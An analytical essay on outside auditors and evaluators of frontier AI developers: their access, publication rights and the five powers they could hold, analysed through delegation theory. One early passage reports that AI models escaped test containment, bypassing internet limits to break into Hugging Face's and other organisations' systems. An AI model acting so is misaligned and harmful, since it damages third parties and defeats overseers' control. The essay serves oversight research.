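# The Powers of External Auditors and Evaluators of Frontier AI Developers

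## Who checks frontier AI developers from outside today

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do now. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the usual American examples. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. These companies test their own models and decide for themselves whether the results are good enough. External auditors and evaluators are outsiders who check that work. Until recently, most of them had temporary access to a model and a few days to use it. Since the autumn of 2026, some have had desks inside the companies.

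Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The precautions that follow a worrying test vary. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer whose model turns out to be good at hacking or biology may make it decline certain requests from the general public, and a developer whose model lies may disclose this or postpone the release. The frameworks also mention outside testing, but they leave the developer to judge when it is appropriate or feasible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as having external parties run evaluations "as appropriate" and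 OpenAI as working with third parties "when available and feasible".

People use the words evaluation, verification and audit loosely, but the differences affect what an outsider may decide. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software watches everything its internal AI agents do. (AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser.) An evaluator would attack the monitor, or stage misbehaviour for it to catch, and report what it missed. Verification is narrower and establishes only whether the claim is true. An auditor would use non-public records to find out whether the company's conduct meets a stated standard, such as its own framework or a law. Brundage and colleagues include verification in auditing, which they define as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems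 and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An evaluator can finish without saying pass or fail, but this is much harder for an auditor, because comparing conduct with a standard produces a verdict of some kind. "Assessor" is the general word for an independent outside body that evaluates or audits.

Brundage and colleagues argue that outside evaluators are needed even if companies publish more, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and because other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". Anthropic makes a similar argument about confidentiality in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or commercial rivals, so the company shows it to a few outsiders and lets them publish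 reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust those outsiders, so their independence and powers are worth debating.

### The assessors

The best known assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and was renamed in December 2023. It measures what models can do unaided and reviews developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry body. SecureBio tests what models know about biology.

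Commercial firms have joined them, including Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and Goodfire, which sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Governments also run institutes. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving early versions of its o3 model to the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, for tests of cyber and biological capabilities, among others. State institutes have an advantage where the relevant knowledge is secret. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes that its members may lack the data or expertise to test in classified areas.

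Private assessors are much smaller than the companies they assess. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit of its kind. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

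Time may constrain evaluators even more than money. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and in the end got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the companies, told NPR that they "have all the bargaining power", and the SecureBio episode fits his view. Assessors also lack common technical standards to cite when a developer offers them less than they need, and the Frontier Model Forum itself says that this lack makes results hard to compare. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of the day on the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an assessor relies heavily on what the company chooses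 to provide.

Even so, access had been widening before the summer. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. That March, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring from inside.

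### The summer of 2026 and the promises that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed limits on their internet access during an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its external testing partners had found OpenAI models acting beyond the intended boundaries of tests, so using outside testers did not guarantee containment either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his allegation that Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that figure. The incidents the companies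 have admitted are enough to explain the change in what people wanted from assessors. They happened in testing and internal use, and Charnock and colleagues trace them to weak monitoring and containment inside the companies. An outsider who questions a finished model over the internet shortly before its release has little chance of finding these weaknesses.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow the pace of development. As a first step, Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, independent people with employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei also said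 evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI spoke days later of "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month with a longer list of conditions, which Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* summarises. They wanted several groups of evaluators at each company, with the same access as its safety employees and full control of what they write.

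The White House accord came on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal;
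- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of the internal and external auditors and ensures that the company addresses what they find.

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and contains no penalty, and no federal agency supervises compliance. It doesn't name an auditor, set a standard for audits, define who counts as independent, or require anyone to publish a report. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Because the accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator", a company could comply by hiring someone to stress-test its monitors, without letting anyone judge its conduct against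 its own framework. Some legislatures have gone further than the accord (Illinois, for example, has passed a bill for yearly independent audits), but outsiders have obtained what they have since October by contract.

### What the companies have agreed since October

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The sources are anonymous, but their account of the companies' starting position is plausible because Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

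Anthropic's terms had moved a long way by 15 October, when it announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a scheme with three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which it named four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Together with the reports by Reuters and ITPro, they give this picture of who was doing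 what by late November:

| Host | Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff; no veto on findings; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Lowest tier; Anthropic approves publication |
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
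| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction of confidential material |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
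| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals during training runs | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes findings |

Even METR's arrangement at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The article adds that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. METR's first report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. Its main conclusions were intact, but most of the evidence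 behind them was redacted, and METR was free to tell readers so.

OpenAI's terms drew sharper criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and can choose which staff they talk to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment was narrower than the one METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They are hardly neutral, since two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC, for *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. But even without their testimony, most people would not call it employee-like access when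 assessments have a fixed length and agreed scope and the company selects the interviewees. OpenAI calls this a first phase and describes the assessors as pilots. It says it shares Transluce's intention to follow up in early 2027 with broader access, including information on how test results inform release decisions.

Mowshowitz also complains that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would be an audit, and OpenAI has so far let in only evaluators.

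When one party delegates authority to act or decide in its place, the party granting the authority is the principal and the party receiving it is the agent, which here does not mean an AI agent. Under the contracts of October and November, the developer is the principal. It picks the assessor, agrees the scope and designates which information is secret, and it has mostly granted the assessor authority to look and to report. Under the accord, a committee of the developer's own board is supposed to see that problems get fixed, but the National Law Review points out that the text does not prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

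Suppose METR's six people at Anthropic conclude that a training run is dangerous, and the company's managers disagree. METR can publish its view, except for what is redacted. It is much less clear whether an assessor in that position should also be able to rule that the company has broken its framework, decide what the framework means in a case its drafters never considered, declare the remaining risk too high, or halt the run.

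## Five powers an outside assessor could hold

An outside assessor could hold any of five powers, and a contract or a law can grant one of them without the others:

- Inspecting and publishing: the assessor gets information from inside the developer, establishes facts and tells others what it found.
- Applying rules: it decides whether given facts comply with an existing rule.
- Elaborating rules: it makes a rule more specific, extends it to cases it does not cover, or replaces it.
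- Judging adequacy: it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether or not the developer followed every rule.
- Sanctioning: it imposes a cost on the developer because of a finding, anything from loss of a certificate to an order to stop.

These distinctions come from the study of international institutions. Governments often let a court or committee exercise one of these powers while forbidding it another, and lawyers and political scientists have developed terms for such grants of authority.

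### How scholars of international law divide delegated authority

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats delegation as one of three features that make an arrangement law-like, along with obligation (whether a rule legally binds the parties) and precision (how clearly it defines the conduct it requires). The three can vary independently. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has precise, binding rules, but the governments that agreed to it gave outside bodies little authority to implement them. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, is vague about what counts as a restraint of trade, and courts and agencies have wide authority to decide.

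On this account, third parties hold delegated authority when they may carry out, interpret or apply the rules, settle disputes, and "possibly" make further rules. The "possibly" distinguishes making rules from applying them, but the two overlap. Abbott and colleagues concede that a body which applies a rule to particular facts in effect makes new rules, "at least interstitially", meaning in the gaps between the old ones.

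Abbott and colleagues' distinction between rules and standards explains why judging adequacy should be treated as a separate power. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, because lawmakers have decided in advance what is unacceptable. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, because somebody has to decide afterwards, on the facts, what it forbids. "Keep the remaining risk acceptable" is a standard with hardly any content apart from the judgement of whoever applies it. Governments do sometimes delegate such judgements. Abbott and colleagues give the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as examples, and they describe the judgements as combining professional standards with "implicit political criteria", which also fairly describes deciding how much risk from an AI system is too much.

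They also observe that where courts and agencies are weak, those governed by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves. The same is now true of safety frameworks, which promise outside testing "as appropriate" and leave developers to decide what that means.

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, divide the subject more finely. They list eight types of authority that states grant to international bodies. Most have a counterpart among the powers of an AI assessor:

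| Type of authority | What the international body may do | Nearest power of an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Research and advice | Gather information and issue recommendations | Inspect and publish |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Collect reports, inspect sites, declare non-compliance, punish it | Inspect and publish; apply rules; sanction |
| Adjudicative | Decide a dispute | Apply rules |
| Regulatory | Implement, interpret or fill gaps in existing obligations | Elaborate rules |
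| Legislative | Create or amend treaties, issue binding directives | Elaborate rules, by replacing them |
| Agenda-setting | Put proposals before a decision-maker, or keep them off the table | None; it resembles escalation, the passing of an unresolved finding to a board or government |
| Policy implementation | Spend money and run programmes | None; the assessor would be doing the developer's work |
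| Redelegation | Pass authority on to another body | None; it resembles subcontracting |

The monitoring and enforcement row has to be split. Bradley and Kelley note that some monitors may only collect and distribute information, while others may determine and declare whether a state is complying. The same distinction separates inspection from rule application. Enforcement ranges from peer pressure, through loss of voting rights, to economic sanctions, military force and prison.

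Interpretation is harder to classify. Abbott and colleagues group it with applying rules to facts, while Bradley and Kelley put binding interpretations under regulation. Each view seems right about some cases. An assessor that interprets a word to decide the case before it is applying a rule, but if its reading also governs everyone's later cases, it has elaborated the rule.

Bradley and Kelley exclude cases where a single state grants authority, for example to a private contractor, because these do not raise problems of cooperation between states. A developer hiring METR seems similar to those cases. Bradley and Kelley's categories still describe what a delegate may do, but their account of the costs and benefits for states may not apply to a company and its assessor.

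### A case about monitoring

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires monitoring to cover 95% of AI agent sessions, where a session is one run of an agent on a task. In the period under review, the company's agents ran 100,000 sessions, and its monitors covered 96,000 of them, or 96%. But the agents also launched 20,000 sub-agent sessions, in which one agent hands part of its task to another, and nobody monitored those. The framework does not mention sub-agents. If their sessions count, coverage is 96,000 out of 120,000, or 80%.

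The company and its numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Its first example is whether a company's monitors cover all deployments.

An assessor that may only inspect and publish would count the sessions, discover the sub-agents and report both percentages. It could explain how the monitors missed 20,000 sessions, but it could not rule that the company had broken its framework. How much it finds depends on its access. An assessor that could see only the monitoring dashboard would report 96% in good faith. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors at OpenAI must involve the company before any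 substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. The engineer who knows about the sub-agents could easily be missing from that list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

The assessors' own demands have centred on this power. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of September, calls for evaluators to control what they write and for openness about methods, findings and the access evaluators received. It also calls for evaluators to be free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. In the monitoring case, two assessors could then publish different views on whether sub-agents matter.

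An assessor with the power to apply rules could also decide whether the company complied. This would take only arithmetic if the monitors had covered 93,000 of 100,000 sessions and there were no sub-agents. Here the assessor must first decide whether a sub-agent session counts as a "session". The purpose of the rule suggests that it does, since a sub-agent may be able to do as much damage as the agent that launched it. But if the company has published figures that exclude sub-agents for a year without objection, it can reasonably argue that everyone knew what they meant. The assessor weighs these arguments and declares the company compliant at 96% or in breach at 80%. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would need at least this power.

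An assessor with the power to elaborate the rule could change it without judging the company's past compliance. It could define a session to include every process that an agent starts, and leave the old figures as they are. It could extend the rule to agents that contractors run on the company's behalf. It could also replace the percentage with a requirement to monitor every agent that holds credentials for production systems. A good reason to do so is that a percentage counts an agent that corrects typing errors the same as one that can delete a database.

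An assessor that judges adequacy can reach a more lenient or a stricter conclusion than one that only applies the rule. Suppose the 20,000 sub-agents only reformatted text on machines with no network connection. The assessor could find the company in breach at 80% and still think the remaining risk acceptable. Now suppose that sub-agents don't count, but that the agents in the 4,000 unmonitored ordinary sessions had access to the company's own security systems. The risk may be far too high, but an assessor that can only apply the rule has to pass the company because, at 96%, it has complied.

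An assessor with the power to sanction could penalize the company by withdrawing a certificate, fining it for each unmonitored session, or forbidding its agents to launch sub-agents until the monitors cover them. Each of these penalties must be based on a finding. Abbott and colleagues make the same point about international agencies that withhold benefits from violators, which must already hold something like the authority to interpret and adjudicate. However, the finding may come from a different body than the penalty. A regulator, for example, could fine the company based on an assessor's count of unmonitored sessions.

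Bad publicity can hurt a company more than a fine, and Abbott and colleagues describe published monitoring as creating "implicit sanctions" for states that want to look trustworthy. Publicity is still better grouped with the powers to inspect and publish, because the assessor that reports 80% does not decide whether, or how much, the report will hurt the company.

### Who can reverse the decision

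Two assessors can both have the power to apply rules but differ greatly in authority. Abbott and colleagues rank methods of settling disputes on a scale from pure political bargaining, through mediation, non-binding arbitration and binding arbitration, up to courts. Their similar scale for making and implementing rules puts recommendations and confidential monitoring near the bottom, monitoring with publicity a step higher, and binding regulations with centralised enforcement at the top. On that second scale, the assessors in Anthropic's lowest tier, who need the company's approval to publish, rank below METR, although both inspect.

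For Bradley and Kelley, the legal effect of a decision depends on whether it is binding and enforceable. Judgments of the International Court of Justice in disputes between states are binding, but the court has no direct means of enforcing them, and the UN Security Council had never enforced one on its behalf when Bradley and Kelley wrote. Nonbinding decisions can also matter. In May 2006 the committee that monitors the Convention against Torture called on the United States to close the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, and its comment received a great deal of attention.

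The ruling that coverage is 80%, and therefore a breach, could be an opinion that the company's managers are free to ignore. It could stand unless the board overturns it and publishes reasons. Or it could be final unless an independent panel or a court reverses it. Even then, the company may be able to avoid the ruling by amending the rule, which it wrote, to exclude sub-agents. Members of the World Trade Organization have a comparable power over their agreements, but three-quarters of them must agree to adopt a binding interpretation, whereas a developer can change its own framework alone. An assessor's binding power to apply rules is therefore worth much less if the developer can change them at will, especially if the changes can apply to the period under review.

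Bradley and Kelley measure a body's independence by how precise its mandate is, what oversight it works under, how it makes decisions, how much control others have over its money, and how permanent its grant of authority is. An assessor on a four-month contract, like Apollo at OpenAI, scores low on permanence.

Abbott and colleagues count precision as making an arrangement more law-like, while Bradley and Kelley point out that a precise grant leaves the delegate less room. If the framework defined a session to include sub-agents, the assessor would only have to divide one number by another. If it required only that monitoring be "adequate", an assessor with power to apply that standard would have a say over nearly everything. Developers who worry about auditors having too much power could reduce the auditors' discretion by writing more precise rules. More precise rules need not be stricter.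 Abbott and colleagues remark that a limit of 55 miles per hour has little effect on drivers who would have gone at 50 anyway. Similarly, a 95% threshold requires no change from a developer whose coverage, as it counts it, is already 96%.

### Two proposals for dividing the work

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions that third parties serve for the Forum's members: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

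Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. In replication, the assessor runs the developer's tests again. Replication would probably return 96% in the monitoring case, because it would repeat the developer's omission. In a methodology review, the assessor checks whether a test measures what it is supposed to, which gives a better chance of finding the sub-agents. A holistic review, the most ambitious form, traces the developer's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe enough.

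For robustness, assessors choose their own methods or attack the safeguards. They might make a sub-agent misbehave to see whether any alarm goes off. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, which is closer to Bradley and Kelley's policy implementation than to any of the five powers. An assessor that helped build a monitor for sub-agents would be a poor choice to check it.

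These functions let outsiders say whether the developer's evaluations match its internal requirements, which is the substance of rule application, and a holistic review comes close to a judgement of adequacy. But developers still decide when and how deeply to involve third parties, and after putting safeguards in place they themselves evaluate "whether the residual risk is acceptable". The Frontier Model Forum's document expressly excludes regulatory compliance assessments, so the omission of sanctions by outsiders doesn't show that the Forum opposes them. The Forum also promised a follow-on publication relating these functions to established terms such as verification and validation, but its *Publications* list had no such title in September 2026.

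*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that a government licenses or designates to check AI developers or systems. Its four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in the growth of independent evaluation, but they propose a narrow role for IVOs. An IVO would test a defined system against requirements set by others, and report what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. The paper's first principle is that an IVO's findings are "evidence, not verdicts". The others are that those who set rules should not apply them, those who apply rules should not police themselves, and those who pay for evaluations should not control them.

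| Power | Frontier Model Forum | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and publish | Third parties test and review; none of their functions includes a right to publish | IVOs test and report; each evaluation produces a public statement of its result and limits |
| Apply rules | Third parties advise; the developer decides | IVOs find whether a system meets the requirements; regulators and courts decide the legal consequences |
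| Elaborate rules | The developer, with recommendations from third parties | Legislators and standards-setting bodies |
| Judge adequacy | The developer | Legislators decide which risks need checking; regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what the findings mean for release or use |
| Sanction | Not covered | Regulators and courts |

In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, IVOs would apply rules as well as inspect and publish. An IVO's report that a system failed a requirement is a verdict in the ordinary sense, but it fits the description "evidence, not verdicts" because it does not bind the regulator or court that decides what should follow. If the company contests the finding, a panel of other IVOs gives a second opinion. Only a separate arbitration authority makes final and binding decisions, chiefly about what information a company must hand over.

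Neither proposal lets the assessor write rules, decide what risk is acceptable or punish anyone. The Forum would leave these powers mostly to the developer, while Kalkar and colleagues would divide them among public and specialist bodies so that no single institution both makes the rules and checks compliance.

The monitoring case exposes a gap in the second arrangement. An IVO that left the sub-agents out of its review would have to say so in its report. But the 95% rule comes from the developer's own framework, and Kalkar and colleagues assume that legislators and standards bodies set the requirements. They don't say who would decide what "session" means in a company's framework. A panel could offer an opinion, but the company could then amend the definition.

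They acknowledge that many of the institutions in their scheme do not exist yet or have no mandate to deal with IVOs. Regulators and courts do exist, but the White House accord makes none of them responsible for acting on an assessor's findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. For now, a report of 80% coverage would go back to the developer, which could treat it as evidence, a verdict or a matter of opinion.

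## What delegation theory says about handing over authority

Economists and political scientists have long studied why anyone delegates a decision and when doing so backfires. They mostly studied legislatures delegating to agencies, or governments delegating to international courts. Their work applies fairly well to a state that lets private assessors rule on AI developers, but less well to a developer that hires its own assessor.

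### Expertise against bias

The most obvious reason to delegate is that the delegate knows more, but the delegate usually has different goals too. A simple model puts this bias and the delegate's knowledge on the same scale.

Suppose a government has to limit how many hours an AI agent may work before a person reviews its work. The right limit depends on facts about the model and its safeguards. The government knows only that the right limit is between 0 and 10 hours, with every value equally likely. The loss from a wrong limit is the square of its distance from the right one, so a limit one hour off causes a loss of 1 and a limit three hours off causes a loss of 9.

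A delegate can miss the right limit because it has a bias, *b*, meaning that it prefers a limit *b* hours longer than the government would choose if it knew the facts. It can also be mistaken about the facts. Call its error *e*, and suppose that *e* averages zero and has variance *v* (the average of its square). The delegate then misses by *b* + *e*, and its expected loss is

E[(*b* + *e*)²] = *b*² + 2*b*E[*e*] + E[*e*²] = *b*² + *v*.

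The middle term disappears because the average error is zero. A government that decides for itself has no bias, but its best guess is 5 hours. Its error variance is the variance of the fact, *s*², which for a quantity spread evenly over 10 hours is 10²/12, or about 8.3. The developer knows the right limit exactly but sets it two hours too long, because reviews slow its agents. The assessor knows the facts imperfectly and sets the limit one hour too long, perhaps because it hopes for more work from the developer.

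| Who decides | Bias (*b*) | Error variance (*v*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed government | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Developer | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Assessor with good access | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Assessor with poor access | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The "ally principle" in political science is to pick the delegate whose preferences are closest to your own. Here that is the assessor, who is the better delegate when it has good access. When its access is poor, the developer is the better delegate, even though the assessor's preferences are still closer to yours. The two are equally good delegates when the assessor's error variance is 3.

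Developers mostly control access, so they have a good deal of control over the assessor's error variance, *v*. A developer that wanted to keep a decision could restrict access until *v* passed 3, and then correctly argue that the assessor knew too little to make it. If better access would remove the developer's advantage in knowledge, that advantage is a weak argument for leaving the decision with the developer.

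The squared loss is partly a convenience. If the loss were simply the distance in hours, the government would lose 2.5 on average by setting the limit uninformed and 2 by leaving it to the developer, so it would still do better to delegate. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) show in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion, the extra dislike of large misses that squaring builds in. The assumption that misses in either direction are equally bad is harder to defend. A limit that is too short wastes staff time, while one that is too long might let an agent do irreversible damage. The developer's bias then matters more than the table suggests, because its limits are always too long, while the assessor's are sometimes too long and sometimes too short.

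Besides choosing who decides, the government can restrict the decision. It could let the developer decide but forbid any limit above 8 hours. The developer would follow its own preference whenever the right limit was below 6 hours, and otherwise choose 8. The government's expected loss would fall from 4 to about 2.9, slightly better than the 3 it would expect with an unconstrained assessor. To set this cap, the government has to know roughly how biased the developer is, but it doesn't need to know anything about the particular model. Laussel and Long (2019) study a voter who writes a constitution without knowing a future politician's preferences. They find that the best constitution sets both a floor and a cap and lets the politician choose in between, and that the range should be wider when the facts are more uncertain. The facts about frontier AI are very uncertain, which favours wide discretion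 within a few firm limits.

In the table, the assessor's knowledge is given, but acquiring it takes work. An assessor that can always say "five hours" and look reasonable has little reason to read the logs. Ball and Gao (2024) analyse restrictions that address effort and bias together. A cap restrains a biased delegate, and a gap in the permitted range makes staying uninformed less attractive. In the example, a government might allow limits under 3 hours or over 7, but nothing in between.

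The government could also ask the developer and the assessor for recommendations and make the decision itself. It can't just subtract two hours from whatever the developer recommends, because a developer that expected this would add two more. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) models a leader who can consult one or both of two advisers. One shares most of the leader's views but has imprecise information, or information that overlaps with the leader's own. The other is more biased but has better or more independent information. Overlap is a danger with AI assessors too. If the assessor takes its figures from the developer's dashboard, the government gets two opinions based on the same evidence.

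### Promises that the promiser can't take back

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, gave a reason for a government to prefer a delegate that disagrees with it. His *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) separates delegation for efficiency from delegation for credibility. As *Agents or Trustees?* (Alter 2008) explains, someone who delegates for efficiency wants a faithful delegate and keeps control over it. Someone who delegates for credibility wants to assure a third party that its interests are safe, and does best to choose a delegate whose values visibly differ from their own and then leave it alone. A delegate that had to follow instructions would not make the assurance more credible. Majone (2000) thought that the European Commission's growing politicisation made its commitments less credible, and he recommended giving more power to independent European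 agencies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test, because the company made a demanding promise and kept the power to withdraw it. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind. Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

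Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report according to which security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and provides for regular risk reports,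 with outside review in some circumstances.

Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published on the day of the release, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the LessWrong discussion of the commentary, one participant replied that the text had clearly presented the policy as unconditional. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he gives it credit for saying so openly.

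Ulysses, the source of the image, had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Anthropic's policy gave nobody outside the company a comparable power to refuse, even for the smaller revisions listed in the policy's version log. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it amended that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats covered. Both changes may have been sensible, but an outsider could not tell from Anthropic's approval alone whether a revision was sensible or just convenient.

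It is less clear that an independent delegate would have done better. An outsider would have faced the same ambiguous evidence about biology, although a delegate can choose caution without proof, as Anthropic says it did. The other two reasons, competition and an unfriendly government, are more contentious. If a pause by one company achieves little while its rivals carry on, an outsider with power to enforce the 2023 text would have imposed a large burden for a small benefit. But those pressures are also the reason to have an outsider, if you think the pledge was valuable because it would hold under competition. The episode can't settle this, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the higher levels.

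Anthropic has since moved slightly towards Majone's position. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which does not commit it to anything. In version 3.2, later that month, it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, so the trust can insist on a review.

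In practice, legislators seem reluctant to leave such delegates unconstrained. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation that gave powers to the Commission, and tried to separate those motivated by credibility from those motivated by efficiency. On Majone's account, the credibility provisions should carry fewer constraints. Franchino found that statutory constraints were generally more associated with the credibility provisions, and called the result surprising.

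### Agents and trustees

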